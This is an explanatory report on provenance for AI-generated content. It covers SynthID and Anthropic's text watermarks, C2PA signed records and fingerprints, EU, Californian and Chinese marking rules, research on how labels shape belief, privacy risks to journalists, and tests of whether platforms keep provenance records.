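Watermark designers have to trade off invisibility, survival after editing and the number of bits stored. A fainter mark is harder to find after editing, and a longer message is harder to recover. Google's team tested invisibility by having its own members try to pick the watermarked version out of a pair while zooming in and out, and aimed for results close to chance. Black-and-white photographs, flat logos and pixel art are difficult to watermark because they have few places to hide a pattern, and Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving some nearly uniform images unmarked.

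Google adds its watermark after generation, so it can use one encoder for all its image models, present and future. Some rival methods build the watermark into the generation process, which can avoid any loss of quality but ties the detector to a particular model. Checking images at scale would be harder if every model had a different watermark, because a checker would have to run many detectors on every picture.

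The detector also needs a threshold. Google's method compares a picture's score with the scores of a reserve set of unmarked images. If *k* of *n* reserve images score at least as high as the picture, the method estimates the probability that an unmarked picture would score that high as (1 + *k*)/(*n* + 1). With 9,999 reserve images, of which 4 score as high, that is 5 in 10,000. The method uses a second set, of watermarked images, to estimate the probability that a watermarked picture would score as low. The detector can decline to answer when neither "marked" nor "unmarked" clearly fits the score better. This method does not assume that scores follow a bell curve, an assumption that can be misleading at very low error rates.

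Gowal and colleagues tested the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners on 10,000 photographs and 30 common edits. They set the detection threshold so that false positives averaged 0.1 percent on strongly edited images. The detector found 99.98 percent of watermarks when the strength of each edit varied at random. When every edit was at its strongest, it found 99.72 percent, while the best of the seven rival models found 83.37 percent. Combinations of edits were the hardest case, and SynthID found 98.06 percent of watermarks in that case.

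Reading the message is harder than finding the watermark. After the strongest combinations of edits, the decoder read 89.46 percent of the bits correctly, leaving about 14 wrong bits in a 136-bit message. It could still detect SynthID in a picture, but without error correction it could not reliably identify which partner's tool had made the picture. Over all 30 edits at varying strength, it read 99.59 percent of the bits correctly, or less than one wrong bit per picture on average.

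These are the developers' own results, and they measure robustness to edits that the developers consider ordinary, not security. Outside the laboratory, detectors can fail even after ordinary handling. EBU Spotlight (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's verification service, found that Google's detector missed an AI-generated image in a photograph of a screen. Results also vary between systems. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. The same survey cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped.

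The paired networks can also mark sound. An encoder makes inaudible changes to the waveform, and training exposes the decoder to compression and noise instead of crops and filters. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google puts its audio watermark in the waveform and marks video frame by frame, with a separate mark on the soundtrack. A check can therefore find a watermark in ten seconds of a video's audio and none in its pictures, which helps when someone has added an AI voice to real footage. *SynthID Detector*, Google's announcement of its 2025 checking portal, describes a similar feature that highlights the areas of a still image most likely to carry a watermark.

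Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it cannot change watermarks on pictures that people have already shared. It has to keep old versions of the watermark detectable for years, so any weaknesses in those versions persist too.

### Who uses watermarks in 2026

The number of items watermarked with SynthID has grown quickly. Google reported 10 billion in May 2025, and Kohli and Richardson reported over 20 billion that November. By May 2026 the total had passed 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio, according to InfoQ (2026). In October it was more than 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), which cites a report by The Decoder. The last two figures imply more than half a billion new items a day. But these totals count watermarks added, and don't measure how many a detector could still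 find or what share of all AI content they represent.

OpenAI applies SynthID in ChatGPT and in its service for software developers. Other adopters include Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation firm ElevenLabs. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as joining "soon", without a date. Shared use partly solves the problem of incompatible detectors, because one check can now cover several companies' products.

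In October Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. Anyone can upload an image, video or audio file to check whether it carries the SynthID watermark, but attackers can also use the tool to test their edits. The detector finds only SynthID, so it returns no result for a picture from a generator that doesn't use it. Google does not list text among the formats the public can check.

Text watermarking has spread more slowly. Gemini has used it since 2024, but Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (August 2026) describes OpenAI's efforts as focused mainly on images and audio. Anthropic began watermarking the text of new Claude models that August to comply with the EU's AI Act. It applied the watermarks worldwide because it had no durable way to limit them to Europe. It uses a version of SynthID-Text with its own key. By November it had added watermarks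 to many older models, ahead of a December 2 deadline, and to supported models that customers use through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model chooses among likely words, because the method depends on that choice. The public also has to take the watermark's presence largely on trust, since *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), an outside test done without the key, was inconclusive.

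### What Anthropic says its watermark can show

Anthropic claims only that a checker with the key can estimate the probability that Claude wrote at least part of a text. With more text, the checker can be more confident that Claude was involved, but not that Claude was the author.

The strength of a watermark depends on how many of the words Claude chose, which can be a poor guide to whose ideas they express. When Claude translates a novel, it chooses every word of the new version, so the translation carries a full watermark even though a person invented the story. An essay that a person wrote and Claude only proofread may carry too little of the watermark to detect.

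The watermark contains no information about the user, their organization or the conversation. This protects privacy, but a school that finds the mark in an essay cannot learn from it who asked Claude to write the text, or when. Anthropic also says the mark has no bearing on who owns a text or is legally responsible for it.

A negative result supports even less. The passage may be too short, it may come from an older Claude model, or it may come from another company's AI, which would have a different key or none. Anthropic expects some of the watermark to survive light editing, but not a rewrite that replaces every word. Its key therefore cannot be used to confirm that a person wrote something, which is often what a teacher or an editor most wants to know.

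## The case for linking records and watermarks

Signed records and watermarks tend to fail in different circumstances, so each could make up for the other's weaknesses. In their study for Microsoft, Young and colleagues recommend that AI providers use both and link them, so that the watermark leads back to the record. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in signed records succeeding, though its researchers describe many ways to defeat them.

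The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, also combines techniques. It concludes that in most cases no single technique meets all four of the EU AI Act's requirements for marks, which must be effective, interoperable (usable across different systems), robust and reliable.

### Recovering a lost record

A C2PA manifest is far too large to fit in a watermark, but a watermark can hold an identifier for a manifest stored on a server. C2PA calls this connection a soft binding because it can survive changes to the file, unlike a hard binding, which is the exact hash inside every manifest.

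Suppose the AI service from the earlier example adds a linked watermark to its picture of a flooded street. Under the method that C2PA describes, recovery works like this:

1. The service adds a watermark containing an identifier to the picture. It does this before computing the hash, because the watermark changes the pixels.
2. The service writes the identifier into the manifest and signs it. It attaches one copy of the manifest to the picture and puts another in an online manifest store.
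3. A user posts the picture on a social network, which deletes the attached copy.
4. A viewer's software reads the identifier from the pixels and sends it to the store, which returns the matching manifest.
5. The software checks the manifest's signature and compares the hash in the manifest with the hash of the picture.

Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* documents a working version. In its example, the software reads a 68-bit identifier from an image, sends both to Adobe's server, and receives the number of the matching manifest. It then fetches the manifest with a second request. Because the user uploads the whole image, Adobe could see which pictures people are checking. Fritz raised the same privacy problem about records stored outside the file.

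The software also has to know which store to search. C2PA keeps a list of the watermarks and fingerprints it supports, and suggests a lookup service that would direct each query to the right store. Creators could then choose among several stores without making their records harder to find.

Recovery can also expose a replaced record. In one of C2PA's examples, an attacker removes a photojournalist's manifest and attaches a new one, but leaves the watermark in place. A viewer's software can recover the original manifest and compare the two. If the attacker replaces the watermark as well, the software finds only the attacker's manifest. The only remaining clue is the attacker's signature, which helps only viewers who know whose signature to expect.

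### What a fingerprint adds

A content fingerprint is another way to find a stored manifest, if the AI service saved the picture's fingerprint with it. This can work even after the watermark is gone, because the fingerprint doesn't depend on a mark in the picture that could be removed.

Fingerprints can also reveal a transplanted watermark. If someone copied the watermark from the flood picture onto a real photograph of a politician, the store would return the flood picture's manifest. C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint inside the manifest, so that software can compare it with the photograph's fingerprint and detect the mismatch.

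Young and colleagues nevertheless consider fingerprints unfit for high-confidence public results, mainly because different pictures can have the same fingerprint. If this happened once in every 100 million comparisons, a search of a billion pictures would return ten false matches on average. Somebody has to check the candidates, so the operator needs to store thumbnails as well as fingerprints, which makes a large database much more expensive. Video adds to the cost because the operator may need fingerprints for individual frames and for the soundtrack.

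A small edit, such as changing the number on a street sign, can also alter what a picture means without altering its fingerprint, so the edited picture would wrongly match the original. An exact hash would reveal the edit. In early guidance, C2PA similarly explained that requiring a hard binding in every manifest prevents attacks that rely on two files having the same soft binding. Young and colleagues would reserve fingerprints for investigators who can examine each match by hand.

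### Microsoft's comparison

Young and colleagues rate the three methods separately and in combination. The table shows some of their ratings.

| Method | Type of check | Resists forgery | Resists removal by platforms | Resists removal attacks | Allows high-confidence results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Exact | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Watermark | Sensitive to noise | No | Yes | No | No |
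| Fingerprint | Sensitive to noise | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Record and watermark | Less sensitive to noise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| All three | Much less sensitive to noise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Linking a record to a watermark combines the strengths of both. Adding a fingerprint gives investigators something to check even when the record and watermark are missing. The fingerprint's rating for resistance to forgery seems generous, because the same study describes attackers altering a picture until its fingerprint matches another picture's.

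No combination resists a deliberate removal attack. Young and colleagues think advanced adversaries can undermine even the best available versions of all three methods. They see recovery as useful mainly against hobbyists and other unsophisticated attackers, and for restoring records that platforms have deleted.

### High-confidence validation

The study calls a result high confidence when a checker can be sure that a file is the one the signer signed and that the signer's statements about it have not changed. To see how often the methods could support such a result, the researchers imagined an AI service that creates and signs pictures in a secure data center, uses all three methods and links them to a manifest store. They listed 60 combinations of results a checker might get from one picture.

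Twenty of the 60 combinations qualify. In 16, the picture still has a valid manifest with a matching hash. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the picture. Some combinations are much more common than others, so these counts are not success rates. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no record, watermark or fingerprint match until more companies adopt C2PA.

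The watermark route works only if someone removed the manifest and left everything the hash covers unchanged, because the hash must match exactly. If the social network also shrank or recompressed the picture of the flooded street, the software could still recover the manifest, but the hash would not match. The mismatch shows that the picture changed, but not whether the change was harmless compression or an added body in the water. Young and colleagues therefore rate the result as low confidence.

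Even a high-confidence result doesn't guarantee that the signer's statements are true. The researchers would vouch for statements Microsoft signed about pictures generated in its own data centers, because Microsoft controls the whole process. They do not think conventional offline cameras can support high-confidence results without secure hardware.

They advise companies that build checkers to consider showing the public only high-confidence results, or at least to separate weaker ones clearly. Journalists and forensic investigators could have access to the rest. To explain why, they give the example of someone who uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph. A checker that reads only the watermark reports AI involvement, which makes the photograph look fake. A checker that recovers the manifest can show the original and the area the tool changed.

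Under this advice, PolitiFact's finding on the Maduro picture would probably count as low confidence because it depended on a watermark alone, yet it was some of the best evidence available that week. Young and colleagues accept that toolmakers must choose between showing a few reliable results and many less reliable ones.

### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. The article doesn't name a technique, but the code of practice that the Commission published on June 10, 2026 does.

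For images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF, signatories must use at least two layers of marking. One is digitally signed metadata, time-stamped where possible, stating that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The other is an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Fingerprints and logs of generated content are optional, and neither is enough alone. A provider may use a different method, even a single one, if it can prove to regulators that the method performs at least as well.

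According to IPTC (2026), C2PA is the only technology that currently fits the code's description of signed metadata, although the code never mentions it by name. A provider might dispute IPTC's reading, because SEAL, the simpler scheme that Fritz describes, also signs metadata.

Signatories must meet the four requirements with all their marks combined, because the layers are meant to cover each other's failures. A provider can rely on the watermark for robustness and on the metadata for interoperability. The marks must withstand ordinary processing, including screenshots, cropping, printing and scanning, and providers must also test them against deliberate removal and copying. But the code sets no maximum error rate. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) points out that common benchmarks do not yet exist, so providers will at first rely on their own tests.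 This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether one layer compensates for another.

The code also requires detection tools, which must be free for most users and cover every kind of mark the provider applies. If the public might see the content, the public must be able to use the tool. Providers may restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, because text detection is less reliable. Forensic detection, the code's name for passive detection, is optional because the drafters did not consider it mature enough.

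These rules partly conflict with Microsoft's advice. A member of the public who uploads a stripped image must be able to learn that it has a watermark, even if no manifest matches. But the tool must state whether its answer comes from metadata, a watermark or forensic analysis, which is close to the clear separation that Young and colleagues recommend as a fallback. They also want safeguards, such as several watermarks or keys, before a company opens a watermark detector to the public, because attackers can learn from its answers. The code encourages protections such as query limits.

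Checking a picture with every provider's detector takes time, and IPTC notes that fact-checkers now have to upload it to each one separately. By February 2, 2027, signatories must adopt a remedy, such as a standard way to send queries to the right detector, a readable sign in the content that identifies which detector to use, or a shared detector.

The code does not require providers to link the two layers. A provider can sign the metadata, add a watermark that indicates only AI involvement, and never store a manifest. If a platform then deletes the metadata, viewers can learn from the watermark that AI was involved, but they cannot recover the rest of the record.

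Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign are still bound by Article 50(2) and must convince regulators that their own methods are adequate. Under European Commission guidance, the authorities will assess those methods individually. Garina puts the likely maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). By November 18 the total was 266, including 103 that had signed the section for providers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on that list, but xAI and Midjourney were not.

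New systems had to comply from August 2, 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market four more months, until December 2, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The transition has only just ended, so it is too early to tell how regulators will treat a weak mark. Another law firm, Slaughter and May (2026), finds it unclear who would be liable if someone removed a robust mark from a deepfake and spread the result.

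### Rules in California and China

California and China also require marks, but they divide the work differently between hidden marks and notices that people can see.

| Jurisdiction | Hidden mark | Visible notice | Start for providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Signed metadata and a watermark, for those who follow the code | Organizations using AI must label deepfakes and some published text | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for existing systems |
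| California | A disclosure naming the provider, the system version and the date | Providers must offer it as an option | August 2026 |
| China | A label in the metadata, with watermarks encouraged | Providers must label content that might mislead | January 2023, with newer labeling rules from September 2025 |

Legislators were still amending California's AI Transparency Act in early 2026, when Young and colleagues listed January 2027 as the date for large platforms' duties and January 2028 for camera makers' duties. The act also requires providers to offer the public a standalone way to check whether content came from their systems.

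California requires both kinds of disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that current technology cannot achieve this. Beginners can erase a visible mark with ordinary AI tools, and sophisticated attackers can remove even the best hidden marks. The feasibility clause gives providers some protection, but the public could still think the marks are permanent.

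China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" also require providers to keep logs, which the EU code leaves optional. They forbid anyone to delete, alter or conceal the labels, whereas signatories to the EU code need only ban tampering in their terms of use. China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, added a requirement for metadata labels but only encourage watermarks. A provider can therefore comply with a hidden label that is lost when the metadata is removed. The EU code's second layer addresses this failure.

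### When a second layer helps

A second layer helps only when it survives the loss of the first. If platforms strip 90 percent of records and processing destroys 5 percent of watermarks, 4.5 percent of pictures lose both, provided the two losses are unrelated. A screenshot removes the record and usually leaves the watermark, but an attacker who redraws the picture with another AI model can remove both at once and may change the fingerprint too. A picture has none of these layers if the generator never added any, as with many open-weight models.

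Linked layers also depend on the manifest store. Suppose a share *a* of copies reach viewers with a valid record attached. Among the other copies, let *w* be the share in which software can read the watermark's identifier, and let *s* be the share of those for which the store returns the right manifest. Viewers can then obtain a record for this share of all copies:

*a* + (1 − *a*)*ws*.

The figures below are illustrative.

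| Situation | *a* | *w* | *s* | Copies with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sharing, reliable store | 10% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Attackers remove most watermarks | 10% | 20% | 99% | 28% |
| Store fails half the time | 10% | 95% | 50% | 53% |

Linking is very valuable in the first row, where records are lost by accident and the store works. But the table counts every recovered record, including those whose hash no longer matches. If the platforms that strip records also recompress every picture, none of the recovered records can give a high-confidence result by Microsoft's definition, and the share of high-confidence results stays at 10 percent in all three rows, the same as without a watermark. Linking therefore helps someone who wants a lead on a picture's origin much more than someone who needs proof that the picture is unchanged.

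The store must keep running for a long time, because people may share a picture for decades after it is made. Young and colleagues say that best practices for manifest stores still need research, including whether to connect them centrally or use a decentralized system. The EU code requires a company that closes to give regulators any detection system it developed itself, if nothing replaces it, but the code's measures for providers do not mention stored manifests. If the service that made the flooded street picture closed and its store went offline, regulators might still be able to read the identifier in the picture, but they would have no manifest to look up.

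## The case against relying on marks for accountability

A mark shows that a cooperative provider's system handled a file. Someone planning a fraud can choose a tool that adds no mark, such as an open-weight model, so critics argue that marks mostly record AI use by people who have nothing to hide. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, Srinivasan (2024) expected watermarks to help manage the bulk of content from popular models but to be of limited use in high-stakes settings.

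High overall coverage can hide poor coverage of deceptive images. Suppose 1 percent of AI images are deceptive, and 95 percent of the harmless ones carry marks but only 20 percent of the deceptive ones do. Then 94 percent of all AI images carry marks, even though four-fifths of the deceptive ones don't.

Srinivasan still considered marking worthwhile, because evading it takes some technical skill and because a detector that catches a large share of AI content is useful. Casual use can also have high stakes. For example, the watermark in the Maduro picture helped fact-checkers identify it.

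### How labels change belief in unlabeled posts

Most people encounter marks as labels on a platform, and labels on some posts can change how people judge the rest. Psychologists studying fact-checking have found an "implied truth effect," in which readers find stories without warnings more credible when other stories carry them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews this research and reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labeling policy to participants.

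*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI labels have similar side effects. In April 2025, 1,354 people, about half in the US and half in the EU, viewed 24 simulated social media posts that each paired a picture with a claim, and said whether they believed each claim. The pictures were either AI-generated or not, and the claims were either true or false, with six posts for each of the four combinations. One group saw no labels, and a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. For a third group, two of every six posts had a wrong or missing label.

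The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

| Picture | Claim | Correct judgments when labels were present |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer |
| Human-made | False | Fewer |
| Human-made | True | No significant difference |

The benefit in the first row was small. Participants correctly rejected false claims 84.9 percent of the time when the AI picture had a label and 82.1 percent when it didn't. Labels also slightly reduced people's overall ability to separate true claims from false ones, which the researchers measured as

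*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *H* is the share of true claims a participant believed, *F* is the share of false claims they believed, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was barely statistically significant. For someone with no bias toward believing or disbelieving claims, accuracy would fall from about 59 to 58 percent.

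Participants in a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues seem to have treated a label as a sign that a post's claim was false and, to some extent, a missing label as a sign that it was true. They did this even in the group with labeling errors. The researchers had considered whether labels would instead make people think harder about every post. They warn that propagandists could exploit these inferences by getting AI pictures past the labeling system.

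The loss of belief in true claims may matter little for now, because few news organizations illustrate stories with realistic AI pictures. The researchers had to create most of their examples of true claims with such pictures by rewriting the captions of false posts. The extra belief in false claims with human-made pictures is more worrying, because people often share old or misleadingly captioned footage, such as the 2024 video presented as footage of the strikes on Venezuela. But an earlier experiment with AI labels on headlines found no such spillover, so the effect may depend on the medium.

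Labels do influence how people judge content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this on a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels in most earlier studies. Half the participants saw an article's text with an AI label and half saw it without one. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects.

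A label's effect also depends on what it describes. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels about how content was made with labels about its potential to mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels that only disclosed AI had little effect on people's intention to engage with them. Warnings about potential harm were better at discouraging sharing. A platform can add an AI label automatically from a watermark or manifest, but it has to assess a post's claims before it can warn that the post is misleading.

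Despite these problems, 76 percent of participants who saw labels in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues said they would like them on real platforms. Yet 67 percent of the group that saw only correct labels thought they had noticed unlabeled AI pictures. The researchers advise platforms to use labels alongside other measures, such as deleting misinformation, and to explore ways of certifying genuine content.

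### Doubt about genuine recordings

Certifying genuine content can make genuine recordings without a certificate easier to dismiss. Deepfakes already make it easier to deny real evidence, an advantage that legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers how this could affect the International Criminal Court. A commander filmed giving an unlawful order might claim that someone cloned the voice, and the judges would have to decide whether that possibility alone justifies further tests, delay or exclusion of the video.

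*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the dividend as the probability that an unsigned recording is fake. As in the earlier calculation about missing records, *c* is the share of genuine recordings with a valid record, and fakes never have one. If π is the share of circulating recordings that are synthetic, the probability is

*D* = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − *c*)).

When a tenth of recordings are synthetic, *D* is 10 percent if no genuine recordings are signed, 18 percent if half are, and 53 percent if nine-tenths are. In the model, nobody can plausibly deny a signed recording, so a signing camera would have helped convict the commander. But as signing becomes more common, an unsigned recording of the same order becomes much easier to dismiss, which harms honest witnesses who did not sign.

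Those witnesses may have no practical way to sign. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, reports that one camera maker planned to offer C2PA only to selected media outlets, through a separate upgrade license. It also cites an election researcher who used C2PA while observing a vote. Certificates that weren't on an approved list triggered warnings about "unknown" origin, which the researcher expected to confuse viewers and cause distrust.

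C2PA (2024) lists related harms in its own assessment, including excluding people with older devices and reducing trust in the accounts of marginalized communities. It answers that the standard is open, global and voluntary, and promises guidance on simpler tools for older devices. Voluntary use offers little protection if audiences or platforms come to expect a signature, because people who decline to sign then lose credibility.

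### What provenance records reveal

Some people avoid signing because a record could identify them. The standard allows a manifest to contain GPS coordinates, the time of capture, the device used and details about the creator. The World Privacy Forum points out that a viewer may see only a short label, while every company that handles the file can read the rest of the manifest, except any redacted parts.

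C2PA removed statements about identified people from its core standard in January 2024. The next month, a separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, formed to develop them as an extension. Under its design, an intermediary can check someone's social media accounts or government identity documents and then attach the verified identity to a file.

The human rights organization WITNESS supports provenance technology but wants stronger safeguards. Its July 2026 report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, illustrates the dangers with seven fictional scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes one about a documentary filmmaker whose editing software attaches her account details to every exported file by default. Unaware of the setting, she secretly submits footage of a labor dispute to a press freedom group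 with her name attached.

In another scenario, a human rights group removes names from footage filmed in a conflict zone, but the manifest still identifies the editing tool. The group has openly signed other videos made with that tool, and few people in the region use it, so a hostile government can work out who made the footage even without the names.

Like Fritz, WITNESS warns that remote checks can leave a log of who looked at a file, when, and from roughly where. It also points out that, without any change to the standard, a government could require journalists to register their identity before publishing signed work.

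C2PA replies that none of this is compulsory. It advises toolmakers to let creators opt in, preview what a manifest will contain and keep control of identifying details. Since version 2.0, its standard assertions cannot include explicit personal information. C2PA also prefers storing data inside the file to storing it on a server, which reduces the need for remote requests. Creators can redact some assertions, such as a location.

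These protections depend on the companies that build the tools. C2PA can advise them, but the World Privacy Forum notes that a product could override the guidance. Redaction is also limited because nobody can redact the list of actions performed on a file, and a redacted manifest shows that something is missing and usually what kind of information it was. A watermark or fingerprint can restore a record after a platform deletes it, but C2PA warns that it can also lead to an earlier manifest that still contains the redacted information, which can expose what a source tried to hide.

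Signatures create a further privacy problem, because a photographer who signs every picture with the same certificate lets anyone group those pictures, even if the certificate contains no name. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares remedies. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each picture, so viewers cannot link two pictures to one phone, but the authority that issued the certificates can still recognize each one. Paquin built a prototype that replaces the signature with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a valid signature from a trusted authority exists without revealing which certificate made it. The original signing follows the current standard, but existing validators cannot read the anonymized result.

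Privacy can also conflict with security, as in C2PA's decision to make online revocation checks optional. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that revocation lists would protect privacy better. A validator could download a whole list of revoked certificates and search it locally instead of sending an online query about a particular certificate.

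Watermarks that contain no user data raise fewer of these concerns, and Anthropic says its text watermark contains none. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires marks that identify content as AI-generated, but it doesn't require them to identify the user. In the newsletter *AI watermarking is not the real trap*, the commentator Savine adds that EU data protection law discourages putting personal data in watermarks, but that providers' logs already connect users with what they generate. Leaving a user's name out of a watermark therefore doesn't make the user anonymous to the provider.

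### From a file to a responsible person

An anonymous watermark protects privacy, but this limits how useful it is for accountability, so some researchers have proposed marks that identify the user. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) proposes embedding a signed user identifier in every AI picture. A separate classifier would examine each picture together with its caption, and investigators would decode the identifier only if the classifier flagged the combination as harmful. Harmless pictures would still contain their creators' identifiers.

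Guan and colleagues give the example of an AI-generated picture of a crowded foreign street. The picture breaks no rules until somebody posts it with the caption "I know your address", which alone makes the post a threat. Finding that AI made the picture doesn't reveal who made it or why.

Even a user identifier might not solve this case. Suppose a travel blogger generated the street scene and a stranger copied it and added the threat. The identifier would lead investigators to the blogger. The identifier would be more useful if the same person had created and posted the image, but investigators would need other evidence to show that.

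Proof of who posted a picture may not settle liability, because a court may also need evidence of intent, harm or missing consent, depending on the law. A watermark on an AI imitation of a singer's voice can be evidence that the recording is synthetic, but it cannot show whether the singer agreed to the imitation.

### Duties that don't depend on marks

Critics who focus more on how people use content can point to laws that regulate its use. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, lets people sue over AI misuse of their voice or likeness. New York requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, with penalties of $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for later ones, according to Starling Lab (2026). Under laws like these, a victim can act against the person who used the content even if no detector finds a watermark.

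Platforms also have duties. Under US federal law, a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake published without their consent can ask a platform to remove it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that the platform must comply within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing this in May 2026, and each violation can cost $53,088. The victim doesn't have to identify the creator or the generator, so this process can stop some of the harm when tracing fails, but it doesn't hold the creator responsible.

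Targeting distribution makes sense if distribution is the main constraint on propaganda. Srinivasan cites scholars who argue that false content was already easy to make and that reaching an audience is harder. Ordinary investigation also remains necessary because, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes, valid credentials do not verify the event a picture depicts. Investigators may find the person responsible without any mark, as Weber's own posts showed.

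These alternatives also have drawbacks. India's rules, in effect since February 20, 2026, combine platform duties with marking. DW reports that platforms must put permanent labels on synthetic content and are responsible if it appears without them. A platform that fails to comply can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law school publication, warns that this pressure could lead platforms to remove lawful speech and rely on automated filters. India's Internet Freedom Foundation says the final rules violate digital rights, according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026).

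WITNESS also criticized India's draft rules, but it doesn't want governments to replace provenance with platform liability. Its executive director, Sam Gregory, argued that "we cannot regulate AI by only regulating intermediaries" and called for transparency and accountability at every stage, from the companies that build AI systems to the people who publish what those systems produce.

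## Do signed records survive ordinary sharing?

A signed record can help viewers only if it reaches them. Most pictures pass through several companies' software on the way, and any of these programs may discard the record even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

### How records disappear

An image file stores its metadata separately from the compressed picture. When someone uploads a photograph, a platform's software typically decodes the picture into pixels, shrinks it to a few standard sizes and writes a new file for each. Many programs copy only the pixels into the new files, so the metadata is lost. Converting a picture to another format can also remove the metadata, and taking a screenshot always does.

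Many news sites serve their pictures through a content delivery network (CDN), whose servers keep copies of a site's files close to its readers. According to IPTC's *CDN analysis*, some of these networks strip metadata while compressing pictures, so a publisher's images may seem to have no metadata even when the publisher carefully added it.

A platform would have to sign a new manifest for each resized file, as an editing program does, because the hash in the old manifest would not match the new file. IPTC therefore advises publishers to sign every version of an image that their systems produce for different screens.

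Metadata is sometimes removed deliberately, but without intent to deceive. A phone may write its location into every photograph, and deleting all metadata is an easy way to keep a user's home address private. IPTC (2019) lists privacy, the protection of sources, and publishing tools that accidentally remove metadata among the reasons that news images arrive without it. Metadata is also removed to reduce file size, especially for thumbnails. Older software may not recognize a manifest.

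When a C2PA record contains sensitive details, IPTC advises publishers to strip all earlier records and attach a new one containing only what they are willing to vouch for, because few tools can yet redact those details. IPTC calls this "clean slate stamping". Readers get a valid record from the publisher, but without the camera's own signature.

### What upload tests found

The simplest way to study the loss is to post files with known records and check whether the records survive. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated one clip with OpenAI's video app Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. None kept the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see.

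Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger audit that October, posting AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with new files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues posted 17 files from ten AI tools on Instagram, TikTok and X for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). They also posted the eight files that were videos on YouTube, and checked for automatic labels a day later.

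| Test | Date | Uploads | Labeled as AI or synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | October 2025 | 1 clip on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator | March 2026 | More than 200 files on 5 platforms | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | September 2026 | 59 uploads on 4 platforms | 36 (61%) |

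The rates seem to be rising, but the tests used different mixes of tools and platforms. Indicator's two audits are the closest to a fair comparison, and every platform except Instagram improved between them. Even in March, a file's result could depend on the device that uploaded it.

Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images in March and 14 of 17 files in September. According to IPTC (2026), in March it seemed to ignore C2PA and read an older metadata field, which Meta's own generator fills in. By September it was labeling pictures from Google and OpenAI, so it has probably started reading other signals, but 17 files are too few to say much about its overall performance.

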